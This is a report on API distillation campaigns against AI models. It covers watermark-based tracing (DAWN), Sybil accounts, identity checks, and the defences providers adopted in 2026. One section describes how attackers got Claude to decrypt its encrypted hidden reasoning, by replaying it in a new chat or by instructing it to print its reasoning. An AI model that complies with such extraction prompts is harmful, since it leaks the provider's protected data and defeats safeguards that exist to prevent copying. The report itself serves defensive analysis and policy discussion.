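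A deposit adds less than its full amount to an attacker's costs because it also pays for queries. Thirty-six deposits of $10 come to $360, but $50 of that goes to queries, so the extra cost is $310, or about $8.60 per account. The attacker can recover some of this by using the remaining credit for another attack. If a model is so expensive that each account would spend $10 on queries anyway, the deposit adds no cost.

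The best available clue to the price of a verified identity is a black market in iris scans for Worldcoin, a digital identity project, where Qian reports that identities from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. If a document-checked AI account cost the same, 36 accounts would cost under $1,080 and 320 would cost under $9,600. The price would deter someone who needed hundreds of accounts to save $2,000 in labelling costs, but not a company trying to copy a model worth millions.

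Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* gives two likely reasons for OpenAI's policy: keeping out malicious developers and tying each developer to a single organisation. Tying developers to one organisation would directly limit Sybil accounts. Identity checks also make DAWN's evidence more useful, because a match can lead to a named person or company rather than just an email address.

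Qian is more sceptical because she thinks each new barrier has created a business in getting around it, with brokers recruiting people in poorer countries to complete the checks. A watermark would then lead to a recruit who might know nothing about model extraction. The 2014 study partly supports both positions, because Google raised the price of accounts but merchants soon found other phone numbers.

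### What honest customers pay

Honest customers have to go through the same checks as colluders. If a provider has a million customers and each check costs one dollar, the provider spends a million dollars to make an attacker obtain 36 verified accounts. If one customer in a hundred gives up during registration, the provider also loses 10,000 customers. These figures are illustrative, but they show why providers prefer to check selectively.

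A $10 deposit is harder on someone who only wants to classify 1,000 pictures than on regular customers, who would spend the money on queries anyway. At 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the person with 1,000 pictures pays $10 in advance for 50 cents' worth of queries.

Identity checks also require customers to hand over sensitive data. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, collects templates of customers' facial geometry. If these leak, customers can't change their faces as they would a password. Anthropic states that Persona holds the ID pictures and selfies, and that Anthropic neither copies them to its own systems nor uses them to train models. These limits reduce the risk, but customers have to trust both companies to observe them.

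Some honest customers can't pass the checks. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and rejects expired documents, digital IDs and temporary paper licences. Other customers pass and still don't get access. A developer complained in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that OpenAI still refused access after Persona approved the developer's documents in August 2025. Another developer, in *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending*, lost access during a programming competition. The account had been switched to prepayment with no credit, and the identity check was unfinished, so the developer couldn't tell which had caused the block. These complaints don't show how often such problems occur.

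There is better evidence that honest researchers turn to resellers. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had used at least one of 17 unofficial services, and 116 of those papers had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the researchers worked in places such as China, where some providers don't offer access. Zhang and colleagues attribute the use of these services to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions, and don't treat it as misconduct in itself.

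Stricter account checks let a reseller attract more honest customers, which makes it easier for an attacker to hide among them. Customers who would each have had a separate watermark become part of the reseller's traffic instead. A provider could reduce this problem by offering cheaper or simpler access to researchers with confirmed affiliations, but regional restrictions would still exclude many of them.

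### Rules on identifying customers

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to establish which of their users were foreign. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supported the aim of preventing malicious use but objected to the method. CDT's *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy* points out that companies would have to demand proof of status from Americans too. Companies would also have to keep foreign customers' names, addresses, card numbers and IP addresses for long periods, which might conflict with European privacy law. CDT wanted the department to limit how much data companies must collect and how long they must keep it.

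In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that Anthropic considered it technically infeasible to block only foreign persons at short notice. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationality, it could perhaps have kept the models available to Americans, but only by collecting the kind of data that worries CDT.

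On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department published a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chip suppliers must now ask whether the customers of certain foreign data centres come from China or other listed countries, and they need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such customers more than a set amount of computing power (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The rule took effect immediately, with public comments due by 18 January 2027 (The Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026).

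The department's legal authority may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to extend its powers. The new rule also requires a licence when remote computing power is used to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries, so it may lead some AI providers to find out more about large customers. But its customer checks are aimed at the supply of chips and computing power and wouldn't stop someone from opening 36 small API accounts to copy a classifier.

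## What campaigns against deployed language models show

Szyller and colleagues expected "a few tens" of colluders. In 2026, AI companies described distillation campaigns against their models that used hundreds or thousands of accounts. Outsiders can't check most of these figures.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and an answer, and attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the firms used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The same month, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone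 their AI models*. The attacks on the larger networks in DAWN's experiments used about the same number of requests.

The later disclosures involve larger campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese firms. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign that had begun on 1 July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

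These numbers are consistent with the estimate of "a few tens" because that estimate was for independent parties, and most of these accounts were Sybils. According to Anthropic, resellers got past registration checks with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys (codes that let a customer's software use an account). An April 2026 White House memo, quoted by ASIS International, also refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

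### How many triggers each account would hold

DAWN was built for classifiers, and none of these companies is known to have used it. Applying its numbers to language models only illustrates the scale of the problem.

The February figures average about 667 exchanges per account. If the API had answered 0.5% of them wrongly, a little more than the highest rate in DAWN's experiments, the average account would have received about three triggers. The rate would have to be about 4% for the average to reach 27, DAWN's minimum for 256 classes, and about 16% for it to reach 109, the minimum for ten classes.

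The table repeats this calculation for other disclosures. Anthropic says only that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts in the February case, so the table assumes 500.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Triggers per account at 0.5% | Rate for 27 triggers | Rate for 109 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | 3.3 | 4% | 16% |
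| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 500 (assumed) | 6,800 | 34 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 | 14 | 1% | 3.9% |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 | 1.3 | 10% | 41% |
| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 0.3 | 48% | impossible |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.02 | impossible | impossible |

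Some of these averages are probably too low. The last two rows cover short periods, and OpenAI counted only requests that matched a particular pattern, so the same accounts may have sent many others. The Zhipu average is correct only if the 273 accounts carried all the exchanges Anthropic counted in that firm's extraction system.

The number of queries per account matters more than the number of accounts. DAWN could tolerate only a few tens of colluders because they shared 100,000 queries, and larger campaigns leave much more evidence. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts in the February case, but its 3.4 million exchanges would have produced 17,000 triggers at a 0.5% rate, enough for 629 accounts with 27 triggers each or 155 accounts with 109. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have produced 755,000 triggers at the same rate, enough for almost 28,000 accounts with 27 each. Even the object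 classifier's original rate of 0.027% would have covered about 1,500 accounts.

A provider that has already linked the accounts would need very few wrong answers. If the API marked about one answer in 480,000, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain 27 triggers, which the judge could test together. But it is far from certain that a copy would memorise 27 isolated errors among so many exchanges.

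### Why real campaigns would be harder to trace

The February report describes a reseller that mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic later found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If three firms shared an account equally, each firm's copy could learn only about a third of the account's triggers, and all three would fail DAWN's 50% test.

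Some of the training data came from people who weren't trying to copy a model. Qian couldn't verify that resellers sell their customers' conversations, but Anthropic now says that SenseTime bought such records from data vendors. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations with American models, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. If a distiller used a stolen API key, correctly matching a copy to an account would identify the victim of the theft.

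Distillers also check answers before training on them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude to score and filter its training data, and Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that such firms have quality checks designed to detect countermeasures. Someone copying a picture classifier often has no better classifier to check its labels against, but a distiller can ask a second language model whether a mathematical answer is right, or run a piece of code to test it. A distiller would therefore probably discard many deliberate errors.

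A provider might need fewer triggers with text, however, because a peculiar wrong answer to an open question could be much less likely to match by accident than a label from 256 classes. If the chance of an accidental match were one in a million, five perfect matches would meet the target for a million accounts. The copy would still have to repeat the answer, and nobody appears to have tested whether copies do this at the scale of these campaigns.

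### How the companies identified the culprits

Anthropic based its February accusations on IP addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), signs of shared infrastructure, and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The evidence differed from firm to firm:

- **DeepSeek:** The accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic says metadata led to specific researchers at the company.
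- **Moonshot:** Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The mixture of account types had made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.
- **MiniMax:** Metadata and infrastructure pointed to the firm, and the timing fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These are mostly kinds of evidence that link accounts to one another, including the coordinated timing that Khilar's method looks for. In its September report, Anthropic says it uses metadata and irregular activity to find resellers' accounts, then tries to attribute the whole network to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. Bans alone may not stop an organisation. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another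 pool.

OpenAI attributed what it called a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that a single actor was behind all of it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told him it was withholding more information "for security reasons". That may be justified, since publishing the clues would help future attackers avoid leaving them, but it means readers can't check the attribution themselves.

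Neither Anthropic, in its two reports, nor OpenAI cited a watermark as evidence. Metadata can show who sent the queries but not what they did with the answers. Anthropic nevertheless states that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train three versions of its Qwen model. In such cases, part of the proof may have come from the conversations. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, so its requests would have described the work.

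A watermark could provide separate evidence that a model had learned from Claude. Anthropic introduced its text watermark too late for these campaigns, because the exchanges it counted for its September report date from March to July. The watermark might help in later cases, but it would not identify the accounts. Some Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi, have public parameters, which would allow the stronger of the tests Sander and colleagues describe.

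### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied to a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February. In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model was the product of distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

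The NSA, CISA and FBI support the companies' accusations. They name six Chinese firms and call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. But the agencies' dates aren't quite consistent. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, though OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. This is a reason to be careful with the details, though it doesn't refute the general accusation.

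Outside specialists question how much distillation matters more than whether it happens. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that distillation was far from the only factor. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains from distillation were "substantial" but that the company couldn't quantify them precisely.

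OpenAI's figures are especially hard to interpret because they count extraction attempts, which the company said were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware notes that the company also didn't give the success rate, the models involved or the number of users linked to Moonshot.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people have accused the same American companies of training on others' data without permission. This complaint about double standards is relevant to how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not to whether the campaigns took place.

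### How the attackers obtained hidden reasoning

Many of the later campaigns targeted Claude's or GPT's reasoning, the text in which a model works through a task before it answers. A student model can learn more from this reasoning than from the answer alone, so providers hide it. The API sends the customer an encrypted copy, and the customer's software returns it with the next message so that the model can continue where it left off.

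Attackers found they could get Claude to decrypt its encrypted reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved the encrypted reasoning from one conversation, started a new one and asked Claude to turn the reasoning back into plain text. DeepSeek used the same method. Alibaba instead added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible answer. Another firm tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign.

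Independent researchers confirmed that the weakness was real. Tom's Hardware describes a paper of 10 August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, which tested services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. After the companies acknowledged the problem, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. This is some of the best outside evidence about the defences, but it covers only those attacks.

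### Anthropic's defences in October

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new measures had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%. The company called this early evidence. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three groups of measures:

1. Anthropic limits the movement of reasoning data between accounts.
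2. A classifier with two stages looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic says its false-positive rate is below 0.1%.
3. Persistent offenders face bans, limits on usage and charges for blocked queries.

The first measure directly reduces the advantage of having many accounts. Attackers often collect material through one account and process it through another, especially after a ban, and this doesn't work if the second account can't read the reasoning. The measure resembles B4B, which makes different accounts' outputs hard to combine. The measure wouldn't stop Alibaba's method, in which the reasoning appeared as ordinary text, so the classifier has to catch that.

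Charges and usage limits make it more expensive to try thousands of techniques to find one that works. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The company can require identity checks when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country.

A fall of 90% may not be enough to stop a large campaign. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by that much, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three firms in February. A fall of 99% would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic says that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

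The Straits Times reports Anthropic's claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, but this figure doesn't measure how many ordinary answers they still collect. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would miss a campaign disguised as normal traffic. We know of no independent test of the overall reduction or the false-positive rate.

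### What the defences cost

The Tribune reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed how much revenue. Distillers can be very large customers, so a provider loses income when it removes them, unless they paid with stolen cards.

The classifier could also block up to one in 1,000 legitimate requests, if the claimed false-positive rate applies to individual requests. That is nearly four times the rate at which DAWN would have given the object classifier's customers wrong answers. A blocked request is usually less harmful than a wrong answer, because the customer knows that something has gone wrong and can try again. But the customer may still have to pay for the blocked request, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out.

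The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, an approach closer to DAWN. The agencies want to make the data less useful, not to prove copying afterwards. If a provider alters only suspected accounts' answers, the only honest customers affected are those it flags by mistake, who could receive worse answers without knowing it.

By December 2026, Anthropic had extended its restrictions on reasoning data. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, on four of its recent models, only the account that produced encrypted reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use that reasoning. Accounts in the same customer organisation are linked automatically. If an unlinked account sends the reasoning, the API drops it and continues, which can make the next answer slower and use more tokens.

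Another restriction stops customers from changing earlier messages, instructions or tools while keeping the reasoning that followed them, because attackers used such changes to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Honest developers also make such changes, for example to shorten a long conversation, and some will have to rewrite their software. They can drop the reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

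The restriction covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For four other models, including Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic finds most distillation among new accounts. Older accounts are therefore more useful for distilling those four models, and a stolen API key may well belong to an older account.
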